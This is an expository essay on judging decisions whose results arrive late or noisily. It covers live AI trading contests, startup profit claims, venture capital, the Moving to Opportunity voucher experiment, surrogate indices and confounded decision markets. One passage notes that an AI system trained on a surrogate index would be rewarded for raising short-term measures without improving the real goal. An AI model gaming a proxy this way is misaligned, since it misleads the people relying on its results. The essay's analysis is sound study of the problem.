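Backtests of AI traders have an extra weakness because a model may have read about the period it is trading. Several groups have therefore let models trade in live markets. In the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, the startup Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each in autumn 2025 to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reported that four lost money, including ChatGPT, which lost 63%. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reported that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max came first with a profit of $2,232.

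Nof1 then entered eight models in four two-week contests on US technology shares. According to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their money. Given the same instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. The article also cites a blogger's survey of 11 such arenas, in which the median model made a profit in only two.

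Two weeks is far too short to identify a good trader. A manager with an excellent information ratio of 1 would have an expected t-statistic of only 0.2 after two weeks, and would need about a hundred such contests to reach 2. The 32 results are also not independent, because the models traded similar shares in the same weeks.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the finishing date can matter. The researchers gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days from January 12, 2026. A version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6 but finished down 20%. All six models finished with losses of between 16% and 31%. The same models lost only 1.1% on average over a month on Polymarket, where they could choose from all the available markets, though one made no trades there.

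Consistent losses like these are easier to interpret than gains because trading costs are not random. An active trader repeatedly pays the gap between the buying and selling price, which Zhang and colleagues say is often 2 to 5 cents per contract on prediction markets. The contests are therefore better evidence that the models traded too much than that they predicted badly.

Academic trading contests have also been short. Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, ran 21 models for 50 days and found that models that ranked higher as chatbots did not necessarily trade better. After two months of live trading, *When Agents Trade* (2025) reported that the software around the model affected results more than the choice among five models. The University of Hong Kong's business school organized six weeks of trading in which Kimi K2.5 earned the most. Its report, *Testing AI in the Real World*,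 noted that trading more often did not necessarily help. None of these contests ran long enough to show that the leader would lead again.

A more informative test runs models through the same market history many times. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six small and mid-size models through three periods of the US market (the rise of 2026, the fall of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020), for 91 runs in total. Two runs that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Ranking models by one run each, as live contests do, is therefore unreliable.

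None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. With a year of data, the typical standard error of alpha was 7.2 points, so only an alpha of about 14 points or more would have been significant. At that noise level, confirming a true alpha of 2 points would take about 52 years. Alpha averaged −2.3 points a year across all runs, with a 95% interval from −4.7 to 0.1. In 2026, a simple rule of buying shares that were already rising returned 19%, while no model averaged more than 8.1%.

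Wang also scored the 9,101 individual purchases and sales by comparing each with the same trade in random shares from the same industry on the same day. Without skill, the models' decisions would rank at the 50th percentile on average, but they ranked at the 54th. Removing the news headlines from the models' instructions, or swapping in another company's headlines, made no measurable difference to their returns.

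Scoring each decision against random alternatives provides the missing comparison. It also helps identify which decisions led to a result, because it separates choosing a share from deciding how much to invest. It could give a trainer thousands of signals a year instead of one, but the signals are noisy, and decisions made on the same day tend to succeed or fail together.

### The startups' profit claims

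Forecasting startups report much better results. At a prediction-market conference in July 2026, the founder of one told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another startup, FutureSearch, claimed that its market-neutral portfolio, built to be barely affected by general rises or falls in the market, was beating the stock market by 25%. The writer believed both claims, but they come from people with products to sell.

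The Kalshi claim of turning $35 into $2 million would be hard to explain as luck if the story is complete. A trader with no edge has at most a 1 in K chance of multiplying a stake by K, because a higher chance would make the bets profitable on average. Here K is about 57,000. Still, if several hundred thousand people each bet $35 equally boldly, a few could get there by luck, and they would be the ones likely to talk about their results at a conference.

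To establish the claim, the company would need to show the exchange's own records for every account it opened, including failed ones, with all deposits. An outsider could then check whether the profit came from hundreds of separate events or a few very large bets, and whether the system earned it by forecasting, by reacting faster than other traders, or by exploiting badly worded rules. A profit from speed would be real but would not make the system a good adviser.

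For the stock-market claim, the length of the record matters most. If the 25-point lead is a yearly figure with a standard deviation of 15 points, the information ratio is 1.67 and the expected t-statistic reaches 2 after about a year and a half. If the standard deviation is 30 points, reaching 2 takes nearly six years. The strongest evidence would be a new record that starts on a date announced in advance, with an independent auditor checking the trades.

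Some independent support comes from a Metaculus tournament on financial questions, where a bot from Preseen, the company behind the Kalshi claim, beat all the human entrants. The poor results in the public arenas do not refute the startups' claims, because the arenas mostly tested general chatbots with few tools. Investors whose systems work also have good reason not to publicize them.

Even a trader with a proven record might not keep earning the same returns. The Kalshi founder said that another 57,000-fold gain was impossible, because the AI had already made the easy profits and others with similar systems were competing for the rest. In that case, past results show that the trader had an edge but not how much of it remains.

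### Prices that move and losses that have not happened yet

Large investors can influence their own results. Suppose a fund owns a million shares of a small company at $10 and buys 50,000 more, pushing the price to $10.50. Its original holding is now worth $500,000 more on paper, though nothing about the company has changed. If the fund tried to sell, the price would fall again and much of the gain would vanish.

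Backtests miss the effect of orders on prices unless the tester adds it, because past prices do not react to simulated orders. Wang's simulation charges each order an extra cost equal to the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of daily trading volume. For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume costs an extra 0.2%, and an order for 25% costs an extra 1%. Zhang and colleagues guard against paper gains by valuing every position at the price the model could sell it for immediately.

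A trader can also look excellent for years by taking a risk that rarely goes wrong. For example, a fund might beat its benchmark by 1% in most months but have a 1 in 60 chance each month of trailing it by 70%. On average it would lag by about 0.2% a month, so it is a bad investment. But 55% of such funds would go three years without a large loss, and 36% would go five. Their information ratios would be very high because the excess return hardly varies until the large loss occurs.

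Selling insurance against market crashes usually brings small gains and occasionally a large loss. So does buying prediction-market contracts at 97 cents when the true chance of winning is 96%. The buyer loses an average of one cent per contract but has a 44% chance of winning all of the first 20 bets.

The waiting-time formula fails here because it estimates variation from the fund's past returns. The CAIA Association, a professional body for investment managers, notes that the Sharpe ratio generally assumes normally distributed returns, under which such extreme losses almost never happen. The full version of Bailey and López de Prado's correction adjusts for lopsided returns, but it also estimates the lopsidedness from past returns, so it cannot account for a loss that has not yet occurred. An overseer has to examine what the fund owns and consider how those holdings would fare in a crash.

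### Venture capital

The fastest way to shorten the wait is to make more independent bets. A trader who is right on 51% of even-money bets has an edge of 0.02 per dollar staked, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the t-statistic reaches 2 after 10,000 bets. At 40 trades a day, that takes about a year, provided the bets are independent and trading costs do not cancel the edge.

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young private companies. A fund may back about 25 companies and take ten years or more to sell its stakes, and one or two great successes often produce most of the profit. Suppose an ordinary investor has a 4% chance of a great success with each company and a skilled one has a 6% chance. In a fund of 25 companies, the ordinary investor will have at least one great success about 64% of the time, and the skilled one will have none about 21% of the time. It would take roughly 850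 investments, or 34 such funds, to have an 80% chance of telling the two apart.

A venture investment's success is also harder to trace back to the decision to invest. The investor often joins the company's board, recruits managers and introduces customers, so the result reflects this help as well as the investor's judgment. Well-known funds may attract the best founders because of earlier successes, so a lucky start can lead to a good record long afterwards.

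Venture funds report the value of their holdings every quarter, but no market sets these values daily. A valuation usually comes from the price that a few investors negotiated in the company's latest funding round, or from the fund manager's own estimate. An AI system trained on these interim figures would get feedback within months, but it would learn to predict what investors think a company is worth, and they may all be wrong for years.

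## Two social experiments followed for years: housing vouchers and job training

A government can closely estimate how people would have done without a social program by holding a lottery for places and following the losers as well as the winners. A venture fund has no such way to find out how a company would have done without its money. Even with a lottery, though, long-term results take just as long to arrive, and the early results can be misleading.

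### Moving to Opportunity

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enrolled 4,604 poor families with children in an experiment called Moving to Opportunity between 1994 and 1998. The families lived in public or subsidized housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, in areas where at least 40% of residents were poor. A lottery put each family into one of three groups. Families in one group received a voucher towards private rent and help finding a home in an area with a poverty rate below 10%. For the first year, they could use the voucher only in such areas. Another group received an ordinary housing voucher without this restriction. The control group received no voucher but could stay in public housing.

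*Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects* (Kling, Liebman and Katz, 2007) reported on the families four to seven years after the lottery. Those offered vouchers lived in safer neighborhoods with less poverty, and the adults' mental health had improved substantially. But the vouchers had no significant overall effect on whether adults could support themselves financially. Among young people, girls did better in education, risky behavior and physical health, while boys did worse.

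The sociologists Clampet-Lundquist and Massey argued that the experiment's intervention was too weak to reveal much about neighborhoods. Katz, Duncan and colleagues replied in *What Can We Learn about Neighborhood Effects from the Moving to Opportunity* that the moves had changed the families' surroundings a great deal. HUD's final evaluation, which used earnings records from 2008, found no effect on the children's earnings either.

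In *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (2016), Chetty, Hendren and Katz then linked the families to federal tax records up to 2012, by which time many more of the younger children had grown up. The table compares the yearly earnings, from 2008 to 2012, of people aged 24 or older in the families offered the restricted voucher and in the control group.

| Age at the lottery | Control group's average earnings | Effect of the voucher offer | Standard error | Effect on those who used the voucher |
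|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | $11,270 | +$1,624 | $662 | +$3,477 |
| 13 to 18 | $15,882 | −$967 | $854 | −$2,427 |
| Adult | $14,381 | −$354 | $622 | −$734 |

The last column shows larger effects because many families never used their vouchers. Among families with young children, 48% did. If an unused voucher changes nothing, the average gain of $1,624 comes entirely from that 48%, so their own gain is about twice as large, or 31% of the control group's earnings. The offer also raised the share of young children who attended college between ages 18 and 20 from 16.5% to 19%.

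The losses among teenagers and adults are small enough to be due to chance. Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving to a very different place disrupts a child's social life, and that teenagers have too few years of childhood left for the better neighborhood to make up for it. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because the children who moved younger also spent longer in the new neighborhood.

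Chetty and colleagues estimate that moving a child at age eight adds about $302,000 to lifetime earnings, or $99,000 in present value, and that the extra taxes would more than cover the program's extra cost. These figures assume that the 31% gain lasts for a whole career, but the oldest of the young children were only about 30 in 2012. The lifetime estimate is therefore a forecast that will take several more decades to check.

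### Why the first follow-ups missed the gains

Chetty and colleagues reran their analysis with the kinds of data that earlier researchers had used. Each row shows the effect of offering the restricted voucher.

| Whose earnings, and when | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 at the lottery, aged 24 or older, 2008 to 2012 | +$1,624 | $662 |
| The same group, 2008 only | +$1,841 | $1,340 |
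| All children, aged 24 or older, 2008 to 2012 | +$303 | $578 |
| Under 13 at the lottery, earnings at ages 16 to 21 | −$31 | $230 |

The younger children's gain was already present in 2008, but only 552 of them had reached 24, too few to distinguish it from chance. Combining all the children hid the gain because the teenagers' losses offset it. Earnings between 16 and 21 showed no gain either, because the effect appeared only once the children had finished their education and started work.

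Earlier researchers had already split the families by city, race and sex, so the gains found after splitting them by age could have been a chance result of testing many subgroups. Chetty and colleagues give two reasons to think otherwise. Before analyzing the data, they had predicted larger gains for younger children, based on a separate study of more than five million families that had moved. They also simulated randomly reassigning the vouchers 5,000 times and examined 12 subgroups each time. A subgroup did as well on five outcomes at once as the young children actually had in fewer than 1% of the simulations.

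The evidence is weaker for earnings alone. A joint test across all the subgroups gives a p-value of 0.11 for the restricted voucher's effect on individual earnings, not significant by the usual standard. The case for a real gain also depends on the results for college attendance, household income and the children's adult neighborhoods, which are mostly consistent with a gain.

### What the lottery adds

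Neighborhood poverty fell even for the control group. A year after the lottery, the group's young children lived in areas with an average poverty rate of 50%. Over all the years until they turned 18, the average was 41%, partly because many control families left public housing without a voucher. If HUD had given every family a voucher, it might have credited the vouchers with all of the fall in neighborhood poverty.

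Families that moved may differ in other ways from families that chose to stay, so comparing the two would not reliably show the effect of moving. Clampet-Lundquist and Massey had found that adults who spent more years in low-poverty areas earned more. When Chetty and colleagues compared the lottery groups instead, they found that the voucher group's extra time in low-poverty areas kept growing for ten years, while the effect on adult earnings stayed close to zero. The earlier finding was probably confounded, because adults with better prospects were also more likely to live in low-poverty areas.

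In symbols, let Y(1) be what a person would earn with a voucher offer and Y(0) what the same person would earn without one. Nobody can observe both. But the lottery makes the two groups alike on average before the offer, so:

E[Y(0) | offered] = E[Y(0) | not offered]

The control group's average earnings therefore estimate what the voucher group would have earned without the offer. Subtracting that average from the voucher group's gives the average effect of the offer. With thousands of families, the researchers can also calculate how much the estimate might vary by chance. They could not do this for a policy that a government adopts once for everyone.

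The new neighborhoods were safer, had better-educated residents and had slightly better schools. The experiment measured the combined effect of these differences, so it does not show which of them helped. It also does not show what would happen if the government offered such vouchers to every poor family, since large numbers of moves could change the neighborhoods themselves.

### Estimating a nine-year effect from eighteen months of data

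A government deciding next year's budget cannot wait fifteen years for tax records. Medical researchers face a similar problem with cancer treatments because survival takes years to measure, so they often check whether the tumor shrinks instead. They call this kind of early stand-in a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many short-term measures into a single prediction of the long-term result.

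They tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a California program from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. The research organization MDRC ran a randomized trial of GAIN in six counties. In Riverside County, 4,405 people entered the program and 1,040 formed a control group. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while other counties put more emphasis on training. State records of employment and earnings cover nine years (36 quarters). Over that time, the Riverside program raised the share of people employed each quarter by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

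Athey and colleagues pretended not to know this long-term result. They used the following steps to estimate it from Riverside's early data:

1. Find other people whose short-term and long-term results are both known. Athey and colleagues used 13,725 people from the trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the program there. A regression on these data predicts each person's employment over nine years from his or her early employment, earnings and welfare payments, along with background characteristics.
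2. Apply the same prediction formula to everyone in the Riverside trial, in both the program group and the control group. Each person's predicted long-term result is his or her surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the program group's average.

In symbols, let S be the short-term measures, X the background characteristics and Y the long-term result. The index is the average long-term result among people in the other data who have the same S and X:

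μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

estimated effect = average of μ(S, X) in the program group − average of μ(S, X) in the control group

A simplified version uses only early employment. In their first six quarters, people in the Riverside program worked about 0.7 quarters more than the control group. If each extra early quarter of work in the other counties went with 8.7 points more employment over nine years, the estimated effect in Riverside would be 0.7 × 8.7, or about 6.1 points.

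### What has to be true

The method depends on three assumptions. Let W be 1 for people in the program and 0 for the control group, and let P indicate whether a person belongs to the experiment or to the other data. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) given X, in the experiment | Among people with the same background, chance alone decides who enters the program |
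| Surrogacy | W ⊥ Y given S and X, in the experiment | Once the short-term measures are known, knowing who was in the program does not help to predict the long-term result |
| Comparability | P ⊥ Y given S and X | People with the same short-term measures and background have the same long-term prospects in both sets of data |

A lottery guarantees unconfoundedness. Surrogacy is the most demanding of the three assumptions, because it requires the program to affect the long-term result only through the short-term measures. Researchers can't test surrogacy or comparability with the available data, because no person's record includes both program membership and the long-term result.

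Surrogacy fails when a program also works through something nobody measured. Suppose a training program raises people's yearly income ten years later by $1,000. Early employment, which the researchers record, accounts for $700. The other $300 comes from greater confidence, which leads people to apply for promotions years later. If the prediction formula comes from people who never took the program, and the added confidence doesn't affect the early records, the surrogate index gives an effect of $700. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

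The unmeasured effect can also be negative. If the program left people with debts that cost them $900 a year, its true effect would be a loss of $200, but the index would still show a gain of $700.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) examines a different failure, which can occur even if the short-term measures capture every way a program affects later outcomes. Suppose people who find work early later earn $5,000 a year more, but $3,000 of that gap exists because motivated people both find work sooner and earn more. A program that gets an extra 20% of people into early jobs will then seem to raise later earnings by an average of $1,000 a year, when the true figure is $400. Hung and Chen correct for hidden factors like motivation using other measures that reflect them, such as test scores from before the training and later surveys of people's confidence in looking for work.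 In data from Job Corps, a US training program for young people, their estimates closely matched the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased.

### How well the index worked in Riverside

The table compares two ways of estimating the nine-year effect on employment from early data. Simple extrapolation assumes that the average effect so far will continue. The true nine-year effect was 6.4 percentage points.

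| Quarters of data used | Simple extrapolation | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index was off by 0.3 points, while simple extrapolation gave almost twice the true effect. The program's benefits shrank over time as people in the control group also found work. The index accounted for this because it used data from the other counties, where early jobs had not always led to later ones. It also estimated an earnings gain of $239 per quarter, close to the actual gain of $249.

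Athey and colleagues report that the index cut the standard error by 35%, though their detailed results for employment show a larger cut, from 1.2 points to 0.6. An estimate based on the index can be more precise than one based on nine years of real results because the index leaves out later chance events, such as illnesses and layoffs, that the early records cannot predict. But it also relies more on the assumptions. If the short-term measures predicted nothing, everyone would have the same index, and the estimated effect would be zero with a standard error of zero.

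Some of the agreement was built in, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which by a rough calculation account for about 30% of the total effect. For the remaining 30 quarters, the index implied an average effect of about 5.0 points, still a good match for the actual 5.3.

Because the Riverside trial lasted nine years, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions directly. With one quarter of data, the surrogacy assumption clearly failed, because people in the program did 5.2 points better over nine years than control group members with the same early record and background. With six quarters of data, the difference was 0.4 points, well within what chance could produce.

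Comparability did fail. With six quarters of data, the nine-year employment rate was 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than among similar people in the other counties, a gap of three standard errors. This had little effect on the result, probably because an error that is the same for everyone cancels out when the control group's average is subtracted from the program group's. Only an error that varies with the short-term measures would distort the result.

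Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data are consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Without comparability, the range is from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4. The data alone therefore do not show whether the program helped.

An official in 1990 could not have used this method in the same way, because the other counties' nine-year results did not exist yet. The official would have needed a prediction formula based on an older group of people who had faced a different job market. The Riverside test was easier because the other three counties ran versions of the same program in the same state at about the same time. The official also would not have known that six quarters were enough, which Athey and colleagues could check only against the final result. They propose a public library of short-term measures that have predicted long-term effects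 in past experiments, so that later researchers can choose their measures in advance.

### Nine trials in poorer countries

The index had circulated as a working paper since 2019, and other researchers have tested it more widely. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) used nine randomized trials from development economics whose final surveys came 5 to 20 years after the program. The programs included cash grants in Sri Lanka and Uganda, treatment for intestinal worms in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan. The researchers hid the long-term results, estimated them with the index and compared the estimates with the actual results.

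On average, the index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome. This happened with every prediction method the researchers tried, including machine learning. They attribute it to channels that the short-term surveys missed and to bias in the prediction formula. The error seemed smaller for simpler programs, but it was unclear whether it grows with the length of the forecast. A formula that predicted the long-term result more accurately in the other data did not have a smaller error in the estimated effect.

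The index's standard errors averaged 52% of those from the actual long-term results, so the index can be closer to the truth despite a small bias. If the bias is always 0.05 standard deviations, the index has the smaller typical error whenever the standard error from the long-term results is above about 0.06. In a simple trial with two equal groups, that means fewer than about 1,200 participants. The index could therefore be the better guide in trials that small, even after the long-term results are in.

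Bernard and colleagues suggest that researchers could treat the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That fairly summarizes their nine trials, but it is risky as a general rule because a program can have early benefits and later harms.

### Many noisy measures

Errors in the short-term measures can also make the index too low. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, assume that a program changes some underlying state, such as a person's attachment to work, which researchers can see only through imperfect measures. In the simplest case there are k measures, each equal to the true state plus independent noise. The index then recovers this fraction of the true effect:

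k × V ÷ (k × V + N)

V is the variance of the true state and N is the variance of the noise in each measure. If V and N are equal, one measure recovers half of the effect, two recover two thirds and nine recover 90%. More measures help because their errors average out, but measures that repeat one another add little.

An ordinary regression with many overlapping measures gives unstable weights. Lal and colleagues recommend ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so spreads the weight across similar measures. The penalty adds some further bias towards zero but makes the estimate less noisy.

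They returned to the GAIN data to estimate the effect on employment in the ninth year alone, which was harder because the early quarters were no longer part of the outcome. The ridge estimates came closer to the true effect when they used 32 quarters of data instead of 16, and closer again when they included earnings and welfare payments as well as employment. Ordinary regression did not improve with the added measures. Assuming that the average effect over the first 32 quarters would continue gave an estimate outside the 95% confidence interval of the true effect, even though only one year remained.

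### What companies have learned

Online companies have far more experience with this problem than governments do. The largest run tens of thousands of experiments a year, most lasting between three days and three months, but they care about longer-term results such as how many customers they keep. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

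The participants said that a complicated index often predicts a long-term result no better than the short-term version of that result, such as using this week's daily users to predict daily users in six months. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Simple extrapolation did badly in GAIN because it got the size of the effect wrong, which matters when a government compares a program's benefits with its costs. It was right that the program in Riverside would raise employment, and companies mostly need that kind of answer, because they want to know whether to launch a change. Nine years also leaves much more time for an effect to fade than two months.

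The experts thought short-term gains rarely became long-term losses, but they gave examples. Facebook switched off its filters against clickbait and similar low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

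Participants also warned that a short-term measure can stop predicting long-term results once a company starts aiming for it. If people who return after seven days tend to stay for months, a team might send everyone a notification every seven days. More people would then return on the seventh day without liking the product any better. Training an AI system on a surrogate index could create the same problem, because the system would be rewarded for any action that raises the short-term measures, whether or not it improves the long-term result.

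Sigerson and colleagues prefer to learn the link between short-term and long-term results from past experiments, because ordinary user data mix the effects of a change with differences between users. For example, people with more free time are more active both this week and next year. But few companies have enough long experiments to learn from, and a link that holds for notifications may not hold for changes to a ranking algorithm. They concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

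### Which early measures would have failed for the vouchers

Moving to Opportunity would have been a hard test for a surrogate index. Soon after the lottery, the young children in the voucher groups had fewer behavioral problems, but these gains largely faded over the next decade, and the children's standardized test scores were no better. An index based on behavior in the first years might have predicted a gain, but one based on later test scores, or on earnings between 16 and 21, would have predicted almost none.

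Chetty and colleagues point out that several other programs for children, including the US preschool program Head Start, have followed this pattern. Their effects on test scores faded, yet the children did better as adults, possibly because the programs improve social skills or self-control, which tests do not measure well. If so, an index based on test scores will tend to underestimate what programs for young children achieve.

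For boys and teenagers, the error could have been in the other direction, or the predicted effect could even have had the wrong sign. Medium-term results were better for girls than for boys, so an index based on them would have predicted larger gains for girls, but the later earnings gains did not differ significantly by sex. Teenagers in the voucher groups committed fewer crimes and had fewer behavioral problems in the first three years. An index based on those measures would have predicted better lives for them, but their estimated adult earnings were lower than the control group's, though not significantly so.

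College attendance rose among young children, as their earnings later did, but the increase was too small to explain the size of the earnings gain. Even if going to college doubled a person's earnings from $11,270, an increase of 2.5 percentage points in attendance would raise average earnings by only about $280, far less than the $1,624 gain. College attendance also takes years to observe, since a child who moved at eight would not reach college age for another ten years.

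The best early measure might have combined the child's neighborhood and age. A year after the lottery, young children and teenagers who had used the restricted voucher both lived in areas with poverty rates about 35 percentage points lower than the control group's. An index based on poverty alone would have predicted similar gains for both. But the younger children had almost ten years of childhood left on average, compared with about three for the teenagers.

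In the study of five million families that moved, each year of childhood spent in a better area added to the gain. That pattern would have correctly predicted larger gains for the younger children in the voucher families, but it would also have predicted small gains for the teenagers instead of the estimated losses. All the families in that study had moved a long way, so comparing them with one another could not show the harm from moving itself.

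## Forecasts that depend on a decision: prediction versus cause

Moving to Opportunity assigned vouchers by lottery, so researchers could learn from the families who received none what would have happened without the vouchers. Most decisions have no such comparison group. A finance minister considering a stimulus package needs two forecasts, one of the economy with the package and one without it, because the choice depends on the difference between them. Two years later, the minister can check only the forecast for the option the government chose.

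Forecasters often use conditional forecasts for such choices, which are forecasts of an event given that something else happens. An organizer might ask how likely a recession is if the government adopts the package, and how likely it is if the government does not. Once the government decides, the organizer cancels one question and later scores the other. But the scored question covers only the cases in which the government made that choice, and those cases may differ from the rest in ways the package did not cause.

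### A policy that does nothing

Suppose the economy is weak or strong with equal chance. The government adopts a certain policy 80% of the time when the economy is weak and 20% of the time when it is strong. A recession follows with probability 0.6 when the economy is weak and 0.2 when it is strong, whatever the government does. In 1,000 such cases, the average numbers would be:

| Economy | Policy | Cases | Recessions |
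|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Adopted | 400 | 240 |
| Weak | Not adopted | 100 | 60 |
| Strong | Adopted | 100 | 20 |
| Strong | Not adopted | 400 | 80 |

Recessions follow 260 of the 500 adoptions (52%) and 140 of the 500 non-adoptions (28%). The gap is 24 percentage points, although the policy has no effect. It exists because the government mostly adopts the policy in weak economies, which are more likely to fall into recession anyway.

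Statisticians write P(recession | adopt) for the chance of recession in the cases where the government adopts the policy. They write P(recession | do(adopt)) for the chance if the government adopted it regardless of the state of the economy:

P(recession | adopt) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52
P(recession | do(adopt)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

The chance of recession if the government never adopted the policy is also 0.40, so the causal effect is zero.

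Suppose a trainer rewards an AI forecaster for its Brier score on resolved conditional questions, and the model has no information about whether the economy is weak. After an adoption, a forecast of 0.52 has an expected score of 0.2496, and a forecast of 0.40 has one of 0.2640. The causal answer scores worse by 0.0144 per question, and by the same amount after a non-adoption, so training pushes the model towards reporting the 24-point gap. Adding more questions does not help, because averaging removes only the noise. A calibration check would not reveal the problem either, because recessions follow 52% of adoptions.

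Mistaking prediction for cause can even reverse the advice. If the policy cut the chance of recession by 10 percentage points in both kinds of economy, recessions would still follow 42% of adoptions but only 28% of non-adoptions. A minister who took that difference as the policy's effect would wrongly reject it.

*Forecasting the way I think about it*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that someone who holds all else equal is hardly forecasting anymore, because a world in which only the policy changes never comes about. Nobody can score such a forecast for a single decision, but a government that faces the same choice many times can score these forecasts if it leaves some of the choices to chance, as in a randomized trial.

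### Betting on the results of a decision

The economist Robin Hanson has long proposed that governments and companies use prediction markets to choose between options. *Policy Markets* (Hanson 1996) uses the example of whether electing Bill Clinton would make a war more likely. Traders would buy and sell four contracts, each paying $1 for one combination of Clinton or not Clinton and war or no war. The same method can estimate the chance of a recession if a policy is adopted. If a contract on adoption with recession trades at 26 cents and one on adoption without recession trades at 24 cents, the market's estimate is 26 divided by the combined 50 cents, or 52%.

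Hanson later called such markets decision markets and named a government run by them futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt the policies that traders expected to raise it. Instead of using four contracts, most newer versions refund bets if the condition isn't met. For example, bets in one market on Tesla's share price would count only if the board fired Elon Musk, and bets in another only if it kept him.

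In the example, an ideal market would show prices of 52% and 28%, the same misleading gap that a trained forecaster would learn. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised this objection in 2015, and the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight popularized it in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). Suppose Musk is a slightly bad chief executive of Tesla, but traders have heard rumors that the chair of the board wants to ruin him, even at the company's expense. Firing him would make the rumors more believable, so traders would expect a lower share price if he were fired, even though the firing itself would raise it.

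Dynomight also argues that letting the market make the decision does not solve the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund traders in the other market.

If traders expect to learn the truth about B before the market closes, a contract on B is almost free of risk. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it and the contract will pay $1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund. Traders therefore pay more for B, although A is the better coin. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold, a play-money betting site, and traders bid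 B far above A.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the result but not the conclusion. The prices were correct by the time Bailey's market closed, because the truth about B had come out a day earlier. Hanson argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and someone later makes a decision that depends on that information. Organizers can avoid the bias by deciding immediately after they read the price.

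Dynomight had described a harder version in which, on any given day, the market is as likely to close as the truth about B is to come out. By a simple calculation, B is worth about 74 cents before the truth is known. If the market closes first, the organizer flips the wrong coin. Hanson would hold a new market before each possible decision date and also let traders bet on waiting, so that no information could arrive between a price and the decision based on it.

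Dynomight gives a short proof that changing the payouts does not solve the problem. Two traders can agree about what would happen if the bet counts but disagree about how the option would turn out if the bet is cancelled. They expect the same payouts, so they bid the same amount. If the market always refunds bets when the price is below some level, their bids do not reveal their different opinions of the option. To avoid this, the organizer has to give each option some chance of going ahead even when its price is low.

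### Testing the remedies

The policy with no effect can be used to test the proposed remedies, because a good remedy should produce a gap of zero. The table gives the prices that well-informed traders would set under each remedy.

| Rule or information | Recession if adopted | Recession if not adopted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision market | 52% | 28% | 24 |
| Traders have an indicator that is right 90% of the time, and it points to a weak economy | 58.9% | 47.7% | 11.2 |
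| Traders know that the economy is weak | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| A coin flip makes 5% of decisions, and all bets count | 51.4% | 28.6% | 22.8 |
| The government randomly drops 5% of the policies it would have adopted, and all bets count | 52% | 29.1% | 22.9 |
| The same, but bets on non-adoption count only after a random drop | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| Bets count only when a coin flip makes the decision | 40% | 40% | 0 |

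Some remedies supply the missing information. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson recommends letting people who know what the decision makers know trade in the market. This works in the example if the price reflects everything the officials know about the economy. Partial knowledge helps much less, since even an indicator that is right nine times in ten, which would be excellent in economics, removes only about half of the gap.

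Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, describes a similar remedy, running separate markets for each state of the economy. But statisticians would have to measure everything that influences both the decision and the result, and avoid adjusting for anything the policy changes. If a policy prevents recessions by reducing unemployment, comparing only countries with the same unemployment rate afterwards would hide its benefit.

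The same essay considers betting on a result that comes long after the decision, so that the result cannot have caused the decision. This does not change the 24-point gap in the example, because the recession already comes after the decision. The state of the economy, which comes before both, causes the gap.

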